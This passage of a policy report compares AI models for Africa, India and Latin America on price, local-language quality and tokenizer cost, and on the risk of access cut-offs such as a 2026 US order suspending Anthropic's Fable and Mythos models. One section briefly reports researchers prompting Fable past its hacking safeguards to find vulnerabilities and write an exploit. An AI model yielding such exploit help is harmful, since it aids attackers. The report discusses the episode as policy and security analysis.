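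DeepSeek's cheapest model, by contrast, rose in price. V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens at its launch in April 2026, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing*. By early September it cost $0.66 off-peak and twice that at peak times. Its better replacement, V4.1 Flash, lowered the off-peak price only to $0.60. Z.ai's prices are closer to OpenAI's, with GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

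One aggressive price cut doesn't make American AI cheap in general. When OpenAI first cut Luna's price in July, Willison (2026) pointed out that Luna had become cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and that Anthropic's cheapest model cost five times as much as Luna for input. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at double the price of its previous flagship, then charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

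A low price is also easier to rely on when the model is open. If DeepSeek raises its rates, customers can buy the same model from another host, whereas customers facing a price rise on OpenAI's Luna have to pay more or change models.

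## Which models work in local languages?

Without further training, American models give the best results in most of the African and South Asian languages that researchers have tested. Alibaba's Qwen starts well behind Google's Gemma in African languages but can overtake it with further training, so the choice is closer for teams that can retrain a model. Most published tests cover models that newer versions have replaced, so they may miss recent progress, especially in China.

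### Why smaller languages get worse answers

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for a model to learn from. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gathered African-language text from three large web collections and found 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 500 million of Hausa, 258 million of Yoruba and only 93 million of Oromo, although Oromo has tens of millions of speakers in Ethiopia and Kenya. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, many of them English.

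A language can have many speakers and still get little attention from developers. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models on Hugging Face for 6,003 languages. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, had no more models than Breton, with about 200,000. These counts suggest where developers have put their effort, but they don't measure the models' quality.

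Developers often make up for the shortage of local-language text by machine-translating English text. This adds vocabulary on subjects that local websites seldom cover, but it also brings in translation errors and a foreign choice of topics. When Yu and colleagues added four million pairs of translated sentences to the training of a mid-sized Gemma model, its scores fell slightly, even though they had filtered out the worst pairs. Many tests are also translated, so a model can do well on an American maths exam in Hausa without knowing anything about Nigerian land law.

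### What extra tokens cost

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers build one by merging sequences of characters that appear often in a sample of text. A common English word usually becomes one token, while a word from a language that the sample barely covered breaks into several, so the same message costs more to send through an API.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) shows the effect with the same greeting in 20 languages. The greeting begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o" in English and "नमस्ते, मेरा नाम जीपीटी-4o है" in Hindi. The table adds the cost of generating the greeting a million times at $10 per million output tokens.

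| Language | Tokens, older tokenizer | Tokens, GPT-4o | Cost, older tokenizer | Cost, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | $270 | $240 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | $900 | $310 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | $1,590 | $450 |

With the older tokenizer, Telugu cost nearly six times as much as English. The new one cut that to just under twice.

Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, counted tokens in 120 pieces of programming help for beginners. The Hindi versions needed 1.72 times as many tokens as the English on GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.86 times on that of Qwen2.5, an older Chinese model. The two tokenizers treat English almost identically, so Qwen needed nearly three times as many tokens as GPT-4o for the same Hindi. Even at a third of GPT-4o's price per token, Qwen would have saved a Hindi tutoring service almost nothing.

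*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 11 tokenizers on 19 African languages. The table shows the average number of tokens per word for some of them.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google (Gemma 4) | Alibaba (Qwen 3) | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 2.37 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 2.55 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
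| Amharic | 8.97 | 3.04 | 6.45 | 9.33 | 11.94 |

Of these five tokenizers, OpenAI's uses the fewest tokens for Swahili and Yoruba. For Amharic, which has its own script, it uses about three times as many as Google's. Qwen's also uses fewer tokens than OpenAI's for Amharic, while Mistral's uses the most.

Somide calculates that a service handling a million queries a month on GPT-5 would cost $1.35 million a year in Amharic and $183,000 in English. This exaggerates the difference because Somide assumes that messages have the same number of words in both languages, when one Amharic word often translates to several in English. Comparisons between suppliers in the same language don't have this problem.

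Better tokenizer design can remove much of the penalty. Ratios in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) imply that Sarvam's tokenizer uses about 16% fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for the same Hindi text. The paper's own largest tokenizer uses 34% fewer.

Somide found no link between token count and accuracy across 15 African languages on GPT-4o. Amharic needed by far the most tokens but scored 59.3% on average, while Wolof needed some of the fewest and scored 37.0%. The sample is small, but it suggests that tokenizers mainly affect cost and speed, and that accuracy depends more on how much of a language was in the model's training data.

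### Does language keep people from using AI?

Microsoft researchers have tried to estimate how many users a country loses because models work badly in its language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) sorts languages by how much web text exists in them, labels countries by their dominant language, and compares the labels with Microsoft's usage estimates for 147 economies. In countries whose dominant language is low-resource, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

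Much of that gap comes from poverty and poor infrastructure. A gap of 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8) remained in a regression that compared countries with similar income per person, electricity supply, internet access and age structure. The regression gave more weight to comparison countries that closely resembled the low-resource group.

Misra and colleagues call this a shortfall of roughly 20% because 2.1 percentage points is about a fifth of the current 10% usage rate. They estimate that about 12.1% of people in these countries would use AI if language were no obstacle, and actual use is about 17% below that figure.

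A regression like this can show that the factors it includes don't explain the whole gap, but it can't show that language causes the rest, because it leaves out other differences between countries, such as schooling, literacy and the price of mobile data. The remaining gap is also uncertain. Two of the four statistical methods gave confidence intervals that just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group carries only as much information as about 21 countries. Because Microsoft pooled African countries, the 147 economies also provide fewer than 147 independent observations.

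Some of the country labels look wrong. Benin, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language, though many people there speak other languages at home. Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also official, counts as low-resource. Such errors could hide part of a real effect. The researchers say that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger estimates.

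A rise in use after a model improved in one language would be more convincing evidence. Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. But GPT-5 also improved in other ways, and South Korea already had good internet access and high incomes.

### Who leads in African languages?

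OpenAI and Google have the strongest published results. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested how well models check claims against evidence in ten African languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 83.0 on the better of its two reported scores. By the same measure, AfriqueQwen-14B, a version of Qwen 3 that Yu and colleagues retrained on African text, averaged 71.2, and Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 56.9. GPT-5.2 is a large closed model and the others are small open ones, so the gap partly reflects size.

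GPT-5.2's lead over AfriqueQwen varies widely by language. In Swahili, GPT-5.2 scored 73.4 and AfriqueQwen 71.8. In Wolof, which was not among AfriqueQwen's training languages, GPT-5.2 scored 79.5 and AfriqueQwen 44.7.

Neither Google nor OpenAI leads in every language. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) rated translations of scientific texts. On its measure of accuracy errors, where lower is better, Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 0.8 in Amharic and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead in Luganda, with 2.1 against Gemini's 2.4. The older GPT-4o had scored 5.5 in Amharic, so results from previous years go out of date quickly.

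Among open models that nobody has retrained, Google had a clear lead over Alibaba in Yu and colleagues' tests. Across seven tasks in African languages, Gemma 3 12B averaged 54.8 and the slightly larger Qwen 3 14B averaged 40.3. The gap was about 26 points in Hausa but only eight in Swahili. Alibaba's newer, smaller Qwen 3.5 4B scored 46.0, up from 31.5 for the previous version and ahead of Gemma 3 4B at 40.3. Google has since released Gemma 4, which these tests didn't include.

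### Who leads in Indian languages?

India has its own serious competitor, Sarvam. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) compared recent open models on competition mathematics in Indian languages and on whether they answered in the right language and script.

| Model | Developer | Mathematics, solved within four attempts | Language and script score |
|---|---|---|---|
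| Sarvam 105B (October version) | Sarvam, India | 94.4% | 79.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, United States | 94.4% | 75.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta, United States | 93.9% | 62.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | Nvidia, United States | 95.3% | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Alibaba, China | 79.4% | 30.0 |

The top four models' mathematics scores are too close to matter much. The second column probably matters more for a service whose users read only one script, and Sarvam and Google are well ahead on that measure. Qwen3 dates from 2025, so its low score is weak evidence about Alibaba's current models.

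Sarvam's smaller model does much worse on facts about India. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam 30B in all ten languages tested, including English. In Tamil, the weakest language for both, Gemma scored 56.9% and Sarvam 33.2%. The largest gap was 28.3 points, in Hindi. An older Gemma model marked the answers, which could have biased the scores towards Gemma 4, though probably not by that much.

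No supplier has made Indian languages work as well as English. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested how well models turn questions into database queries, and every model did worse in Indian languages. Across five Indian languages, the average drop was 6.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7.0 for Sarvam 105B and 18.6 for Gemma 3 27B. India's results for Bengali, Tamil and Urdu may also be some guide to how models perform in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Pakistan, where they are tested much less.

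The evidence for European models in India is weak. The Mistral-based Sarvam-M came first in *Inspect India Evals* (2026) with 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for Gemma 2 and 53.3% for Qwen 2.5. Most of the task scores are multiples of 10% or 20%, which suggests that some tasks had as few as five or ten questions. With so few questions, Sarvam-M's 2.3-point lead over Gemma 2 could be due to chance.

### Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages

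Most Latin Americans speak Spanish or Portuguese, which all the main suppliers handle well, but a model can work well in Spanish and still know less about Latin America than about Spain. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 88.0% of cultural questions about Spain and 81.5% of those about Latin America, both in Spanish. Mistral Large scored 85.4% on Latin America in Spanish and 84.3% on Brazil in Portuguese, about four points better than GPT-4.1-mini on each. This is Mistral's best result among these regional tests, though the full GPT-4.1 came first in another of the study's comparisons. PatagonIA, a model made for the region, did not beat the general-purpose models.

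Comparisons of current American, Chinese and European models in Quechua, Guaraní, Aymara or Nahuatl are much harder to find, so no country has a demonstrated lead. Researchers are still working on basic translation. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) reports that machine-generated training examples raised translation scores, which measure overlap with human translations, by about four points for Aymara, two for Guaraní and less than one for Quechua. The Aymara translations were still poor.

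### How a weaker model can end up ahead

Yu and colleagues retrained six open models on about 25 billion tokens covering 20 African languages, along with some English, French, Portuguese, Arabic, mathematics and code. Each score is an average over the same seven tasks.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 31.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 |
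| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 |

Qwen overtook Gemma even where the Gemma model was larger. The researchers had also tuned their training recipe on Gemma, so the method did not favour Qwen.

Their explanation is that Qwen already reasoned well in languages such as English and mainly lacked African vocabulary and grammar. Retraining supplied those, so it could apply its existing skills in the new languages. The results by task support this. Qwen 3 14B's score on African-language mathematics rose from 16.6 to 45.0, while Gemma 3 12B's rose only from 25.2 to 32.1. In translation, which depends more on knowing the language, Gemma stayed slightly ahead.

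The gains hardly spread to languages missing from the training text. In a later experiment with Qwen 3.5 4B, the average score for five such languages, including Luganda and Wolof, barely changed from 32.3. The score reached 48.6 after the researchers added text in those and other languages. The project used up to 64 high-end chips, far more than most African teams have. Anyone who can't afford to retrain a model, or has no text in the language, is better off choosing one based on how well it works before retraining.

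American AI also contributed to Qwen's success. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate 324 million tokens of the training text into African languages.

### Speech for people who cannot read

About a third of adults in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read, and many who can read never learned to write their first language. A chatbot that handles only text is of little use to them, even if its grammar is good.

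A voice service can use three models in sequence. The first turns speech into text, the second writes an answer and the third reads it aloud. ChatGPT's voice mode worked this way before GPT-4o, which handles sound directly. A team using separate models can choose them from different suppliers, but errors in one model carry over to the next. If the first model transcribes the name of a crop wrongly, the second will answer the wrong question.

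Meta has made the first step, transcribing speech, easier with *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), an open speech-recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, including many varieties of Quechua and Nahuatl. A team could pair it with Qwen, or use a model that processes speech directly, as Sunbird did with Gemma.

### Local builders of data and models

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers founded in 2019, has produced much of the data needed to train and test African-language models. Its members translated news articles into African languages and showed that a few thousand good translations could markedly improve existing models, including ones from Google and Meta. They also helped create the tests that Yu and colleagues used.

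AI4Bharat, a lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, publishes text, translations and thousands of hours of recorded speech in India's 22 officially recognised languages. It trained its own translation system, IndicTrans2, but adapted OpenAI's open Whisper model for speech recognition and built a Hindi chatbot on a model derived from Meta's Llama 2. Sarvam's founders both worked with AI4Bharat before starting the company.

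Groups that collect local-language data build on whichever open model suits the job. They publish most of their data, so Google and Alibaba can train on it as easily as a start-up in Lagos can. Local data projects therefore tend to improve every supplier's models rather than give one country a lasting advantage.

### Is language an American advantage?

Google and OpenAI have an advantage in local languages, but not all American companies do. Before retraining, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored less than two points above the Chinese Qwen 3 8B in African languages, and nearly 20 below Google's Gemma 3 12B. In Indian languages, Nvidia's Nemotron models were good at mathematics but poor at using the right language and script.

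China's position is the hardest to judge. Qwen 3.5's improvement over Qwen 3 suggests Alibaba has put more effort into African languages, but none of these comparisons includes Qwen3.8-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K3. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) presents a public leaderboard for up to 200 languages. It updates automatically, so it may show a change in the ranking sooner than published papers do.

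## Can a foreign government cut off access to a model?

A government with authority over the developer can cut foreigners off from a closed model within hours, as the United States did in June 2026. It can't take back open weights that someone has already downloaded, though it may be able to stop that person from buying chips, renting servers or getting the next version. The damage from a cutoff depends mostly on how quickly a user can switch to another model.

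### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of security partners. Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and acted on it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

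At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

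Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off that night for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws it exposed minor. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get from China.

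In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people suspected the real motive for the June order was to punish the company further. If they were right, a customer in Lagos or Lima would have lost a service because of a quarrel between an American company and its own government.

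The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else still had to wait, and Fable remained unavailable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced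 AI models*).

In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the US government asked it to, though no order required it.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions of export-control law that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner in every country, which had no precedent.

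It is also doubtful that giving foreigners access to a model counts as exporting it, because someone who uses Fable never receives its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as long as they did not receive the underlying technology.

The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

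Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. The weak legal case for the order should give foreign ministries little reassurance, because such lawsuits usually take months and the outage lasted less than three weeks.

Congress could also remove the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in June and would explicitly let the department regulate remote access. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

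Few internal checks seem to apply either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent standard for when to use it.

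### How India, Africa and Latin America reacted

India, Anthropic's second-largest market, reacted most strongly. Within two days, proposals emerged for an annual AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion), along with calls to use more open-source and Chinese models, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Each year, the fund would spend nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's total allocation.

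The government responded more modestly, asking NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them, according to Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The government also wanted more data centres in India, which would keep processing in the country. But India would still depend on foreign chips and software frameworks, as Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) points out.

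India also sought reassurance from American officials. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in its IT ministry, raised the order with them at a summit in Washington in late June. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said afterwards, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. The Americans told him that access would not be a problem for trusted partners. The "trusted partners" that regained Mythos the next day were American organisations. It is unclear what makes a country a trusted partner or what India could do if it lost access anyway.

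In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) argues that India should use the size of its market as leverage instead of trying to build a rival to the best American models. No global AI company can easily give up a country with around a billion internet users. This is good advice for India, but countries with much smaller markets, such as Uganda or Bolivia, could not follow it.

The Senegalese commentator Mohamet (2026) took the order as a warning within a day, writing in *Fable 5 et Mythos 5* that some AI had become so strategic that access could now depend on nationality. African governments mostly kept their options open. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said in August that the country would not align with Washington or Beijing on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side*). In September, less than three months after Fable came back, Kenya signed a declaration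 with Anthropic to cooperate on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*).

Commentators in Brazil also reacted. In *Governo dos EUA restringe acesso a modelos avançados de IA*, published on a website for accountants, Brunelli (2026) wrote that the order had revived debate about how far companies depend on foreign technology. In *Acesso à IA é a nova expressão da soberania mundial*, Degaut and Cademartori (2026) presented access to AI as a new measure of sovereignty, comparable to access to oil in earlier periods.

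By late July the criticism had spread so far that the US government told its diplomats to counter claims that it could switch off AI models overnight, according to TechCentral's *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash* (2026). Those claims were hard to counter because Anthropic had turned off two models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter.

### Sanctions and unsupported countries

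The June order was new because it applied to a particular model and to all foreigners. People in some countries have never had normal access to American chatbots.

Sanctions are one way a government can restrict access to a model. The American embargo on Cuba and the broad sanctions on Iran stop American companies from selling most services there without a licence. Some internet communication tools are exempt, but companies often stay away anyway because a mistake could bring a large fine.

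Companies also decide for themselves where to operate. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and blocks users elsewhere. In 2025 the list left out Belarus, although American sanctions there targeted particular people, companies and goods rather than the whole economy. OpenAI also began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, when no American law required it to.

Access can depend as much on who owns a company as on where it is located. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than half owned by organisations from unsupported countries such as China, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned phone company in Nairobi could therefore lose access while a Kenyan-owned competitor kept it.

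These exclusions help explain DeepSeek's large market shares in Cuba, Belarus and Iran. People there can sometimes reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides their location, but they may also need a foreign phone number or bank card. For many of them, DeepSeek is the best chatbot available. Kenyans and Indians can use ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek for free, so DeepSeek's share in those countries is a much better indicator of what people prefer.

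Cuba and Belarus are a better guide to what might happen if the US government permanently excluded another country. Many of that country's chatbot users would probably move to DeepSeek.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A company can also lose service because of sanctions that neither its own government nor its supplier's has imposed. Nayara Energy, which is 49% owned by Russia's state-controlled oil company, Rosneft, owns a refinery in western India with about 8% of the country's refining capacity. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of its response to the war in Ukraine, but India and the United States did not.

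Four days after the EU's decision, Microsoft, an American company that does a great deal of business in Europe, cut off Nayara's access to Outlook email, Teams messaging and data it kept on Microsoft's servers. Nayara, which had paid for its licences, sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

The Nayara case didn't involve a language model, but many companies buy AI models from the same cloud providers that handle their email and files. If Nayara had run its customer service on an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, it could easily have lost access to the model too.

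The dispute strengthened the case in India for domestic software, though other factors contributed. The government had already started moving official email to a platform from the Indian company Zoho, and in October 2025 the education ministry told its staff to use Zoho's office software too. By then the United States had imposed a 50% tariff on many Indian goods, which gave officials another reason to avoid American suppliers. When the Fable order came eight months later, India had already debated replacing American software with its own.

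### Could Washington punish people for using Chinese models?

Users of Chinese models can keep the weights, but the US government could make those weights harder to use in business. So far it has mostly restricted what its own agencies buy.

One concern since the summer of 2026 is that the US Commerce Department might add Chinese developers such as Moonshot to its Entity List. American companies, including Anthropic, accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a large scale. As of mid-October, the department had not added any Chinese developer to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

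Adding Moonshot to the US Entity List probably wouldn't stop people from using its models. The list restricts the sale of American technology to a company but doesn't forbid anyone to use that company's products. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet Curacel in Nigeria and Coinbase in the United States both use its GLM models. Financial sanctions from the US Treasury would be much more serious, because they would bar Americans from almost all dealings with the company. American websites would then probably stop hosting its models.

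Some proposals would instead make American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. None of these is law. If one passed, services such as OpenRouter might drop Qwen and DeepSeek, and an African developer who rents those models by the token would have to find a host elsewhere. A developer with a downloaded copy could keep using it. The harshest bill, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 and Congress has not passed, would ban imports of Chinese AI technology into the United States.

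Bans on government use already exist. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and the US defence act for the 2026 fiscal year required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

Congress has considered going further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop all federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the Pentagon's ban to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and several others, and to models substantially derived from theirs. Neither had become law by mid-October. The FIREWALL bill will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

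The wording on derivatives would cover Egypt's Karnak and the Qwen versions of Uganda's Sunflower, however much local text their developers added in training. Few African companies sell software to the Pentagon, so the direct effect would be small. But a Kenyan start-up that hopes to sell to American government contractors would have a reason to choose Gemma over Qwen. Companies might avoid Chinese models long before any ban applied to them.

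### What users can lose

The table shows what a supplier, or a government with power over it, can withdraw from four kinds of user.

| | Chatbot | API | Open weights on a rented cloud | Self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes, within hours | Yes, within hours | The cloud account, but the same weights are available elsewhere | No |
| Stored data | Conversations and uploaded files | Files and any fine-tuned model on the provider's servers | Anything the user has not copied elsewhere | No |
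| Updates | Yes | Yes | New versions | New versions |
| Support | Yes | Yes | Help from the cloud company | Any outside support contract |
| Chips | The provider's problem | The provider's problem | The rented chips | New chips and spare parts |

A chatbot user is the easiest to cut off, but a student who loses ChatGPT can open Gemini the same evening.

API users may not know that they depend on a model. A ministry could buy a customer-service tool from a local company without knowing that it sends questions to Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search for such connections, and noted that software set to use the latest model automatically might have switched to Fable. It also warned that a replacement model might need new checks before companies used it with customers. A hospital that had approved one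 model for summarising patients' notes could not safely switch to another immediately.

Open weights on a rented server are safer, but only if the user can switch to another provider. A Brazilian company that runs Qwen on Amazon's cloud could lose its account, as Nayara lost its email. If it had copies of its data and any fine-tuned weights, it could rent a server from another company and resume work, probably within days. Without those copies, it might lose months of work.

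Self-hosting gives the most protection, but a ministry's machines will eventually need replacing, and most advanced AI chips are American designs. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have capped how many chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, but a later administration could introduce a similar one.

A downloaded model also becomes outdated. It will work as well as it did on the first day, but it won't have information about new laws or prices unless its owner supplies it, and competitors will soon have something better. China has drafted export controls that could affect future releases from its companies. The US government could also try to stop American companies from publishing new weights. Its legal case might be stronger than it was for Fable, since giving a foreigner a model's weights looks much more like an export than answering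 a question does.

### How dangerous is the dependence?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thinks the June order showed the world that America can withdraw access to AI. According to Gardels in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Ng says the order pushed many governments towards open weights because no one can take those away.

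There is good evidence for the pessimistic reading. Customers had no warning and no way to appeal, and the government kept the power to issue another order, which could last longer. In June, Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality, so Americans lost Fable too, which presumably added to the pressure on Washington to lift the ban. Lawyers are now telling AI companies to consider whether they need such checks. If developers install them, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans.

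On an optimistic reading, the risk turned out to be small. The order covered two models that were three days old, so hardly anyone could have built an essential service on them. Older Claude models still worked, as did models from OpenAI and Google, and full access returned in less than three weeks. American AI companies want foreign customers, and exporting American AI is official US policy. Kenya evidently didn't see the episode as a reason to avoid Anthropic.

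How much harm a cutoff would do depends on the user. A start-up that uses Claude to write advertisements can probably ignore the danger, because it could change models in an afternoon. But if a health ministry has clinics across the country relying on one closed model every day, three weeks without it could do real harm, even if the US government later reversed its decision.

The ministry can protect itself without giving up American AI. It could use Claude for everyday work and keep a downloaded model, Chinese or American, that it has already tested on the same tasks and can start running at short notice. The backup would probably give worse answers, and somebody would have to maintain it, but these are fairly small drawbacks for a service that can't stop. India has the money and engineers to build its own models, but for most of Africa and much of Latin America a tested backup is more realistic.

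## Will Chinese companies keep giving their models away?

Chinese companies will probably keep publishing the small models that most developers use, but are less certain to keep publishing their largest ones. Some companies now want big commercial users to pay, Beijing has drafted export rules for the most powerful models, and a new American rule may delay the next ones. People who have already downloaded a model's weights will be affected only if they want a newer model.

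### What a company gains

Training a large model costs millions of dollars, and publishing the weights lets competitors sell access to it. At least eight other companies do so with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A developer that gives its model away needs to benefit in some other way.

Alibaba has the most obvious commercial reason to give its models away, because it sells cloud computing. A company that tries Qwen for free may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it, although Sunbird can run its Ugandan version of Qwen without paying Alibaba. Alibaba's cloud revenue was 34% higher in the quarter to September 2025 than a year earlier, and the company credited demand for AI. It is hard to say how much of that growth came from open models, since Alibaba also rents out chips and sells closed models.

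Publishing R1's weights in January 2025 helped DeepSeek build a reputation. Few people outside the industry had heard of the company before then, and within days its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. A good, free chatbot would have attracted users anyway, but the open weights let engineers everywhere test DeepSeek's claims, and many then vouched for the model.

Reputation also helps companies recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese technology publication in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to join. But well-known engineers can attract rival employers. Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek-V2, for its own open-model team.

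Outsiders improve open models at no cost to the developer. They find faults, compress the weights for smaller machines and adapt the models to run well on particular chips, as Nvidia and AMD have done with Chinese models. Competitors benefit too. Moonshot avoided many experiments by giving Kimi K2 much the same design as DeepSeek-V3. Open release may therefore help the Chinese industry as a whole more than it helps the company that pays for the training.

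That helps explain why the state encourages companies to release their models openly. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued an AI plan that supported giving students academic credit for contributing to open-source projects. Companies have so far mainly gained official goodwill, which matters more now that the government is deciding which models they may export.

### Signs of retreat

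Alibaba has kept some of its recent Qwen models closed, including Qwen3-Max in September 2025. But it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a larger and better model, so it seems to decide case by case. Baidu, the Chinese search company, has also done both, publishing its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025 and then keeping ERNIE 5.0 closed.

MiniMax and Moonshot still publish weights but have begun to ask more of large commercial users. Kimi K2's licence only required the biggest of these users to credit Moonshot, but Kimi K3's, like MiniMax's recent licences, requires them to agree to commercial terms or share revenue. These changes are unlikely to affect a ministry's chatbot or a ten-person start-up. A mobile operator or a bank with millions of customers should have a lawyer read the licence for the exact version it plans to use, because the terms may differ considerably between versions.

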